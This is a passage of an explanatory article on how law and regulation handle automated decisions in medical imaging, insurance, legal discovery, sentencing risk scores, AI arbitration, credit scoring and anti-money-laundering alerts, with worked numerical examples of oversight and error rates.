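Gonzalez and Newberger see the guidance as part of a push towards deregulation. The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation", and the agency issued them without seeking public comment beforehand. Besides relaxing its position on single recommendations, the FDA deleted a statement that a risk score for a specific disease always counted as a specific diagnostic output. Gonzalez and Newberger think earlier policy on low-risk software was sometimes too cautious, but they ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score without proper validation can harm patients.

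Cooley calls the updates incremental. The four criteria are the same, and much of the guidance restates earlier interpretations with more examples. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* likewise warns developers not to assume that any single output is now acceptable.

Both descriptions are accurate, but the loosening matters more here. Some products that would have needed FDA review under the 2022 guidance can now reach doctors without it, even though the statute is unchanged. Under the 2022 policy, a doctor given a list of three drugs also had to choose among them, whereas a doctor given a single recommendation can simply agree.

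### Software that reaches a conclusion alone

The FDA has let software go further in eye care than in radiology. In April 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, which screens adults with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months, without a specialist checking the photographs first. The FDA has since cleared competing products.

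In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 90%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would refer 87 of them and 90 healthy patients. A specialist can correct the 90 needless referrals, but the other 13 patients with the disease would hear that they could wait a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the care patients would otherwise get. Many people with diabetes don't have their eyes examined every year, and for them an 87% chance of detection is a clear gain. It may be a loss for patients who would have seen a specialist anyway.

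Oxipit received European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. EU law puts software that informs medical decisions in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause serious deterioration (class IIb) or death or irreversible harm (class III). ChestLink is in class IIb. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* supposes that Oxipit argued that a missed abnormality could seriously harm a patient but not kill one. An X-ray that has waited three months in a backlog is unlikely to show an emergency, and emergency patients should get a CT scan if doctors suspect something critical.

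That reasoning is much stronger for outpatients than for an emergency department, and Hardian Health found no public statement of which patients the software was for. Oxipit reported a sensitivity of 99% and no clinically relevant errors in its pilots, but no peer-reviewed study of the product existed when it received the certificate. The company recommends that a hospital first run the software on old X-rays, then use it under supervision, and only then let it report alone.

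A certified product can be lawful to sell while its intended use in a hospital remains legally doubtful. Hardian Health reads EU and UK radiation laws as making a trained human responsible for evaluating an X-ray. At the time, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists also called for a person to check every AI output.

ChestLink does not fit any of the four US radiology classes. Triage software may not remove a case from the queue, and the other three classes assume that a clinician reviews the image. To sell such software in the United States, a company would have to persuade the FDA to create a new class, as Viz.ai did, or seek full approval.

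### Reports that AI drafts and a radiologist approves

Companies are developing software that writes most of the report for a radiologist to sign. In 2026, the FDA gave breakthrough designations to at least three such products. Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced one in March for Cognita's chest X-ray model, and Aidoc (2026) announced another in June for First Read. The third went to Harrison.ai, whose November press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes software that also uses earlier scans and the patient's history.

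A breakthrough designation from the FDA does not permit a company to sell its device. Palmer (2026) reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the FDA had authorised no generative AI tools for radiology as of June, though some practices were using them in research studies. Harrison.ai's product was still investigational in November. According to Harrison.ai, only 16% of devices with a breakthrough designation have received marketing authorisation.

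These drafts are hard to evaluate with tests designed for one finding at a time. First Read's designation covers four life-threatening findings, while a full draft could mention any of thousands, each with a location, a severity and a comparison with earlier images. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing every one would be "infeasible". Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of these models, found that they were weak at measuring and locating abnormalities and that some of their findings were invented. She worries that radiologists will dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre reports.

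Checking a very accurate model's draft reports would still be demanding. Suppose a draft contains 20 statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent. About 18% of drafts would contain at least one error, but the radiologist would have to read 100 statements, on average, to find one. Blankemeier expects radiologists to move from dictating reports to checking and editing them.

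In a pilot study, a Harrison.ai draft cut reporting time by 49% compared with unaided reading. The company also found that its drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist missed, across 14 kinds of finding. These results show why hospitals want the software, but they don't show how carefully radiologists review the drafts. The time saved could come from typing less or from looking less closely. A study could separate the two by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many remain in the reports radiologists approve.

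### Insurers may automate approval but not denial

ChestLink and the eye-screening software can close a case without a specialist only when they find nothing wrong. If they miss something, the patient bears the harm and may not know about it. Many insurers require approval before they will pay for a treatment, a process called prior authorisation, and some US insurance rules also let software close the easy cases. If the software wrongly approves a request, the patient still gets the treatment and the insurer bears the cost.

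California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment. In 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas also passed laws restricting automated denials.

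The federal government adopted a similar division in WISeR, a Medicare experiment that began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Software can support approving a request, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse it. The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for inappropriate care, so the clinician who is supposed to protect patients from wrong denials may work for a company that earns more from denials.

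Much depends on that clinician. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 requests deserve approval and that software immediately approves 800 of them. The remaining 200 go to a clinician, and half of those also deserve approval. The software has denied nobody, but a clinician who assumes that the remaining requests are weak could wrongly refuse up to 100 patients. If clinicians fall behind, those patients also wait longest, even if nobody refuses them. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, and lawsuits against insurers already dispute whether the doctors who signed denials had really considered the cases.

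## Legal rules on risk scores, document review and judgments

Under FDA rules, triage software may not remove a scan from a radiologist's list. In lawsuits, however, courts let software set documents aside, and nobody reads most of them. Courts are stricter about AI that more directly informs a judge's decision. In Wisconsin, for example, a judge may consider a risk score but may not let it determine the sentence.

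### How software ranks documents in a lawsuit

In a US civil case, each side must search its own files for documents that the other side has requested, a process called discovery. Documents that fit the request are "responsive". A company may hold millions of emails, so its lawyers often use predictive coding, also called technology-assisted review. Reveal's *Predictive Coding 101*, a software maker's manual, describes the promise as starting with 1,000,000 documents and reviewing fewer than 10,000. The process usually works like this:

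1. Lawyers read a small set of documents and label each one responsive or not.
2. The software learns from those labels and gives every document in the collection a score.
3. Lawyers label more documents and the software updates the scores. In the newer version, continuous active learning, it keeps sending them the highest-scoring unread documents and learns from each new label.
4. The lawyers stop at a cutoff. This may be a particular score, or the point at which few new responsive documents are turning up.
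5. They read a random sample of the documents below the cutoff to see what they have missed.

The cutoff depends on money as well as relevance. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) was a sex-discrimination case involving about three million documents. The defence proposed to review only the 40,000 with the highest scores, at an estimated $5 each. Judge Andrew Peck approved predictive coding but refused to set the cutoff before anyone had seen the results.

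A document ranked below the cutoff normally stays out of the case, even though no judge has excluded it, because the other side doesn't know it exists and so can't ask for it. The ranking therefore decides whether these documents can become evidence.

### Sampling the discarded documents

Lawyers call the final check an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of sampled documents that turn out to be relevant, as Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier* explains. When responsive documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection must be very large to give a useful estimate of sensitivity, which lawyers call recall. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, gives this as the reason the elusion test is popular.

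As with other audits of unflagged cases, the rate can be low even when the search was poor. Suppose the lawyers find 5,250 responsive documents and leave 950,000 documents below the cutoff. They sample 2,400 of the documents below the cutoff and find 12 that are responsive, an elusion rate of 0.5%. This suggests that about 4,750 responsive documents remain there, so the search found only a little over half of the responsive documents. Because of chance in the sample, the search's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 39% to 68%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that inadequate searches are more likely when lawyers take only an elusion sample.

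The test has two other weaknesses. It gives every document equal weight, so an email that proves discrimination counts the same as a routine calendar notice. And the lawyers who judge the sample usually work for the side that would prefer that no relevant documents turn up.

Courts accepted predictive coding because the law requires only a reasonable search. Practical Law (2016) called *Da Silva Moore* the first federal opinion to approve the method, but found that lawyers had been remarkably slow to adopt it, partly because of its statistical procedures. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Judge Peck treated a party's right to use it on its own documents as settled law. A year later, in *Hyles v. New York City*, he declined to force the city to use it. According to *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022), another federal court did order the city to use it, after plaintiffs in a housing discrimination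 case had complained for two years about slow discovery.

Legal teams that don't rank documents often use a keyword search instead, which also leaves most documents unread. Like the overloaded reader in the queue model, a team that can't read everything does better with a good ranking than without one. But unlike a radiologist, who gains nothing by missing a tumour, a company can win a case because its search missed an email.

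### What Wisconsin allowed in *Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed for corrections departments. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

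These scores compare a defendant with a group of similar people. Wisconsin's corrections department gives the example of a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has often failed on supervision. That person will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences came to 11 years, six in prison and five under supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that Northpointe's secret formula made the scores impossible to challenge, that the scores described a group and not an individual, and that COMPAS took gender into account.

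In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed the facts, but he could check the facts themselves, such as his number of arrests, and argue that the scores were wrong. The justices thought using gender made the scores more accurate. They also thought more information would help a judge fit the sentence to the individual, and they worried about decisions that rest on a judge's intuition.

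The court set limits, however. A judge may use a score to help decide whether to keep a low-risk offender out of prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision and what conditions to impose. Scores may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not be the deciding factor on safe supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must list these limits and should warn that:

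- Northpointe does not disclose how it calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

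The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. A judge who decides that an offender can't live safely under supervision will usually choose prison. If low scores keep some offenders out of prison, the scores help determine who goes there.

### Whether anyone can check compliance

When Loomis asked for a new sentence, the judge said that the original one "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight. Yet at the original hearing, the judge had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge's later statement may well be true, but no one can test it, because the judge can't sentence Loomis again without having seen the scores.

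Two justices wrote separately about how judges should use COMPAS. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" it but not "rely" on it. The difference is in how the judge reasons, which the transcript might not show. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. An appeals court could check for that discussion, but it would show how well the judge understood the tool, not how much the score affected the sentence. Abrahamson added that her own court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked, received few answers and then refused a brief from Northpointe.

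A judge's written reasons can't establish whether risk scores decided a sentence. Suppose that, without scores, a judge would send 40 of 100 defendants to prison. With scores, the judge sends the same 40 and ten more, all borderline cases with high scores. Each of the ten has a record or an offence serious enough for the judge to give honest, independent reasons for prison. All 50 explanations comply with *Loomis*, but the scores decided ten of the cases. In a ProPublica article that Urban Milwaukee republished as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly said that, all else being equal, a high score makes a defendant much less likely to avoid prison or get the minimum sentence.

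A court could detect this effect by withholding scores at random, as researchers did with bail scores in Dane County, Wisconsin, and checking whether judges who had the scores sent more people to prison. In the example, the comparison would show a difference of ten in every 100 but would not identify the ten, so it could show that courts were breaking the rule without giving any one defendant grounds for appeal. Override rates are little help here because COMPAS does not propose a sentence for the judge to reject. They are more useful for bail tools that recommend release or detention.

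Loomis challenged the use of risk scores only at sentencing. In bail decisions, judges mainly ask whether a defendant will return to court and avoid committing new crimes, so a risk score addresses most of the question. A sentence is also meant to punish and deter, which is why the court said risk scores were poorly suited to setting its length. A rule that the score must not decide the outcome is harder to follow at a bail hearing, where the judge has fewer other factors to consider.

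### Rules for AI that helps judges

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is meant to help a court or arbitrator research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Software for office work, such as removing names from published judgments, is outside this class. High-risk tools are legal, but their makers must test and document them, and must enable the people overseeing them to disregard the output and stay aware of automation bias. According to the Act's preamble, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". EU data protection law separately restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

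Under the EU AI Act, a tool can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The maker assesses this itself and must document its reasoning. But the maker may not be able to predict how much a judge will rely on a summary of the evidence. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties for uses such as this to as late as December 2027.

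China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that limits AI to an auxiliary role. AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Its output is only for reference, and the judge remains responsible for the judgment. The opinion also encourages courts to use AI to suggest similar cases, assist with sentencing, draft documents and warn when a judgment departs from the usual result. A judge can ignore such a warning, but if a supervisor also sees it, the judge may find it easier to follow the software than to explain the departure.

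### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* reports that the association trained the model on more than 1,500 real awards (arbitrators' decisions).

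The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a procedure in which the parties submit their arguments and evidence, then correct the AI's summaries. The AI analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews that analysis and can give the AI feedback. The AI then drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues.

According to the website, the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February, describe its role more strongly, stating that both parties, by choosing the process, consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of this draft, and nothing takes effect until the arbitrator signs. The award is normally due within five business days after the parties' last chance to comment.

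The AI also chooses the human arbitrator from the association's roster. A party can object on grounds such as bias, in which case the AI picks someone else. The rules don't describe how it chooses. If its criteria came to favour arbitrators who rarely change its drafts, review would weaken without any change to the rules.

The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, and they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in any related court case, so a losing party can't find out whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. The association could calculate an override rate by comparing its drafts with the final awards. Publishing it would be more informative than the website's promise of "100% Human Judgment".

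The tool had not produced an award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), which predicted that the association would extend the tool to other types of case later that year. The association advertises cost savings of 35% to 45%. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association hopes to eventually use the tool in consumer and employment cases. Consent would mean less in those cases if a company's standard contract committed a customer or worker to the process in advance.

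California's legislature took a stricter view in its bill SB 574, which ComplexDiscovery quotes as forbidding arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an early version would keep the AAA's tool out of arbitration based in California. Lawmakers sent the bill to the governor in late August, according to California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026). The bill's wording clearly covers a preliminary decision by AI, but it covers a summary of the evidence only if summarizing counts as part of decision-making.

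### A Quebec award that cited invented cases

An arbitrator in Quebec dismissed a care provider's claim for about C$1.2 million because the provider had missed a deadline. The award cited court decisions and legal scholarship that did not exist. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set the award aside in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The invented sources were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, and by failing to check them, the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision to AI.

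The court saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, and accepted that decision-makers get help from clerks, research assistants and translators. It distinguished the case from rulings about Chinook, a spreadsheet program that shows Canadian immigration officers information about applicants. Federal judges had upheld decisions made with Chinook because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made them.

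Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the court could have upheld the award if the arbitrator had verified the sources, or if the false ones had been a minor part of it. This makes the ruling hard to apply to software that invents fewer sources. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without obvious errors such as invented cases. As such errors become rarer, arbitrators could delegate more to AI while leaving less evidence of it.

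US federal law lets courts overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor, doubts that an invented citation would be enough by itself to overturn one. Bloomberg Government describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a plaintiff accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025 without ruling on the accusation.

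### Why a person should decide, and the reply

The Quebec court gave several reasons for requiring a human decision-maker. One, quoted from an earlier ruling, is that people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. This is also an argument against AI drafts, because an arbitrator who edits a finished draft may never test their first impression in this way. The AAA's procedure preserves some of that test by having the arbitrator review the main issues before the AI drafts the award.

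Accountability is another reason, because the parties chose a particular arbitrator and can expect that person to answer for the award. However, the AAA's rules protect arbitrators from liability and from having to testify. Judges and arbitrators had similar protection long before AI, but it matters more when the parties can't tell who did the reasoning.

The court also feared that people would lose confidence in justice if they believed an opaque machine had made the decision. The force of this prediction about public attitudes varies from case to case. Two building firms that both chose an AI process, for example, have less to complain about than a criminal defendant who can't refuse a risk score. The court's claim that programs follow fixed logic towards "a predetermined result" is weaker, because it describes older software better than language models, and the court goes on to say in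 the same judgment that AI works statistically.

Defenders of AI can reply that human judges are inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Differences in the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so having a human decide offered those applicants little protection against arbitrary treatment.

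A consistent program can still be wrong, and one that many courts use can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, while a harsh judge affects only the people who appear in that judge's court. AI can also help reduce inconsistency without writing the first draft. An arbitrator could record a provisional decision and brief reasons before seeing the AI's proposal, and a second arbitrator could review the cases where the decision and the proposal differ. This would keep the discipline of writing reasons and show how often the AI changed the arbitrator's mind, but it would take some of the time the software is supposed to save.

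## Financial rules on credit scores, alerts and advice

In December 2023, the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision about the borrower, even though the agency that calculates it doesn't lend the money, just as the company behind COMPAS doesn't sentence anyone. US lenders may let software reject loan applications, but the law requires them to tell applicants why. When a bank reports a customer for possible money laundering, the customer gets no explanation because the bank is not allowed to tell them about the report.

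### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU court treats this right as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects.

If "solely" were read literally, a bank could avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. Guidance from European regulators therefore requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius objected more broadly in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018) that partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination as fully automated ones. A bank employee who decides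 on a loan after seeing an AI system's assessment may lack the time or skill to question it, or may follow it to avoid blame. An EU experiment with lending staff has since tested this concern.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions the rule covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. According to the regulators' guidance, targeted advertising typically doesn't have a significant enough effect.

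An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests.
- The person explicitly consents.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The software's decision therefore stands unless the person challenges it. If it refuses 1,000 applicants and 20 ask for a review, the other 980 refusals stand without a human having looked at them.

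### A refused loan and a score of 85.96%

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts whether consumers will pay their debts. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes each person will behave as others in the group have. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong.

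SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). If that is a probability of paying, about one in seven comparable people would be expected not to pay. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but refused to list the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions about contracts.

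OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) reproduces the Court of Justice's answer of December 7, 2023.

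The court applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

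The court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Noguera describes a bank employee as having made the final decision to refuse OQ's application. The court didn't mention such an employee in its judgment or examine how carefully anyone at the bank had considered the application.

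The court also worried that dividing the work between two companies would leave people unable to use their right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ this information, and the bank generally couldn't provide it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling still allowed credit scores, but SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law provided one. The judges doubted that it did, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, suggest that agencies could also argue that a score is necessary for a loan contract. They consider consent a weak basis, since people would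 probably lose out by refusing and so couldn't consent freely.

### A test that depends on the lender

Under this ruling, the same score can count as a decision if a bank uses it as its only criterion, but as information if another bank treats it as one factor among several. Verfassungsblog points out that this is hard to apply, because the agency must tell people about automated decisions before it knows how a buyer will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may use it too. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had proposed a slightly narrower test. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, that test required the lender to draw strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice", which an agency might be able to observe. The court left that phrase out of its final wording.

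Boardman and Lölfing call the premise of the ruling questionable, because credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to rely on the score alone. But the court was concerned with what lenders do, whatever they have promised. An agency could answer both criticisms by asking lenders for their refusal rates at each score and no longer supplying scores to those that don't provide them.

Refusal rates can overstate a score's influence, however. Suppose 100 applicants have poor scores, and one bank automatically refuses 95 of them. At another bank, loan officers who have never seen the scores refuse 90 of the same people because of their low incomes and high debts. When those officers start using the scores, they refuse 95. Both banks now have the same refusal rate, but at the second bank the score changed only five outcomes. To measure a score's influence, a bank would have to withhold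 it from its staff in some randomly chosen cases, the same test that would reveal the effect of risk scores on sentencing.

### Later rulings and new laws in Europe

Later in December 2023, Austria's highest administrative court applied the SCHUFA test to software that rated jobseekers' prospects. The court sent the case back to a lower court to establish how much employment counsellors relied on the ratings. The test therefore applies beyond credit, and it requires evidence of how the people given the scores use them.

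The EU court ruled on trade secrecy in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the agency had actually used her data to reach that result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Defendants in Wisconsin have no comparable right to learn how COMPAS weighs the facts about them.

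The EU's revised consumer credit directive lets borrowers ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review whenever a check of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. Member states were due to apply it from November 20, 2026. The check doesn't have to be "solely" automated, so a lender can't escape these duties by showing that an employee took part. The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tools likewise never covers tools that profile people.

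The United Kingdom has moved towards allowing more automation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced the UK version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

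The UK test and the SCHUFA test can give different results. Suppose a loan officer reads every application carefully but refuses almost everyone with a poor score. The officer's involvement is meaningful, so the refusal probably isn't automated under the UK test. Under SCHUFA, the agency may still have made an automated decision when it calculated the score. Before the Act passed, Cloisters, a group of barristers, argued that UK courts should follow the EU court's approach, although its ruling doesn't bind them.

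In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Commission kept three grounds for automation, so part of the difference is whether the law starts from a prohibition or a permission. Starting from a prohibition makes it harder for a company to argue that an unclear case is allowed.

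National governments sought to restore the prohibition. The compromise described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) does so, but it would let an automated decision count as "necessary" for a contract even when a human could make it. This would matter a great deal in lending, where a human could almost always make the decision, because a bank would no longer have to explain why its loan officers can't.

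The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own when *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) was published four days later, and talks can't begin until it does. A June draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026). The original Article 22 still applies until any agreed changes take effect.

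### Automated refusals with reasons in the United States

US federal law does not require a human to take part in the decision to refuse a loan. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the applicant the specific reasons for a refusal, or notice of the right to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender normally has 30 days to respond to a completed application.

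The official commentary on Regulation B suggests ways to derive reasons from a score. In one method, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
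| Payment history | 35 | 60 | −25 |
| Amount of debt | 25 | 40 | −15 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 22 | −2 |
| Income | 35 | 28 | +7 |

The applicant scored 115 against an average of 150. The letter would list payment history and debt as the main reasons. An applicant who has never missed a payment would then know to look for an error in their credit record.

This method suits a scorecard that adds up separate points. In a more complex model, the effect of debt may depend on income, the age of the account and dozens of other factors, so there is no single correct way to divide the result among them. Two reasonable methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and the applicant can't tell which better describes the model.

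The duty to give reasons has a clear advantage over Article 22 because it applies whether software or a loan officer refused the application, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding an employee who approves every output. Its weakness is that nobody has to reconsider the refusal, so an applicant may learn exactly why the software turned them down and still have no right to a human review.

Another US statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, treats the credit agency's role in almost the opposite way to the SCHUFA judgment. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it. But the lender must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. As Verfassungsblog notes, the agencies must also disclose scores and key factors to consumers who ask, however a lender later uses them. The law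 closes much of the gap that worried the EU court without settling whether the agency or the lender decided. These duties are in the statutes themselves, so they still applied in 2026 regardless of changes in regulators' guidance on AI.

### From a money-laundering alert to a report

Banks must also look for signs that customers are laundering money. In a typical US bank, a case passes through several stages:

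1. Monitoring software compares transactions with fixed rules or with the customer's usual behaviour. A series of cash deposits just below $10,000, the level at which banks must report cash transactions, may trigger an alert.
2. An analyst checks the alert against the customer's records and either closes it or passes it on.
3. An investigator looks at the customer's wider activity and may ask for documents.
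4. Compliance staff decide whether to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank normally has 30 days after detecting facts that may justify a report.

The alert flags activity, and the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. A report doesn't establish that the customer did anything wrong, but the bank may also close the account. Because the law keeps these reports secret, the customer can't challenge one or learn whether it led to the closure.

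Most of the alerts that banks review do not lead to a report. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 US banks and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is one report for every 25 alerts, in line with the industry's usual estimate that 90% to 95% or more are false alarms. The share of useful alerts is probably somewhat higher than one in 25, since a single report can cover several alerts.

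A "false alarm" here is only an alert that didn't lead to a report. The analyst may have closed it by mistake, and a bank may file a weak report to avoid criticism from regulators. In the same survey, law enforcement contacted the median bank about roughly 4% of its reports. The rest weren't necessarily useless, because investigators can search reports without contacting the bank. Banks therefore rarely learn whether their analysts were right, so it is hard to measure how accurate the analysts or the software are.

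To reduce the workload, some banks use a second program that scores the alerts and closes the least suspicious ones, or sets them aside unless something else happens. No analyst sees these alerts, so the software decides that the bank will not investigate them. If the program learned from analysts' past decisions, it may repeat their mistakes. For example, if analysts have routinely dismissed a certain pattern of payments between small companies, the program will learn to close those alerts, and no analyst will get another chance to notice the pattern.

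When a bank lets software close alerts, the damage depends on how many of the closed alerts deserved a report. Suppose a bank has a million alerts, of which 40,000 deserve a report, and its analysts recognise 90% of those, or 36,000. Software then closes half of the alerts. If one in 1,000 of the closed alerts deserved a report, the bank misses 500, and 39,500 remain for the analysts to find. With half as many alerts to read, the analysts need to recognise about 91% of those, only slightly more than before, to match their previous total. But if one in 100 deserved a report, the bank misses 5,000. Only 35,000 remain, so even perfect analysts would find fewer than before.

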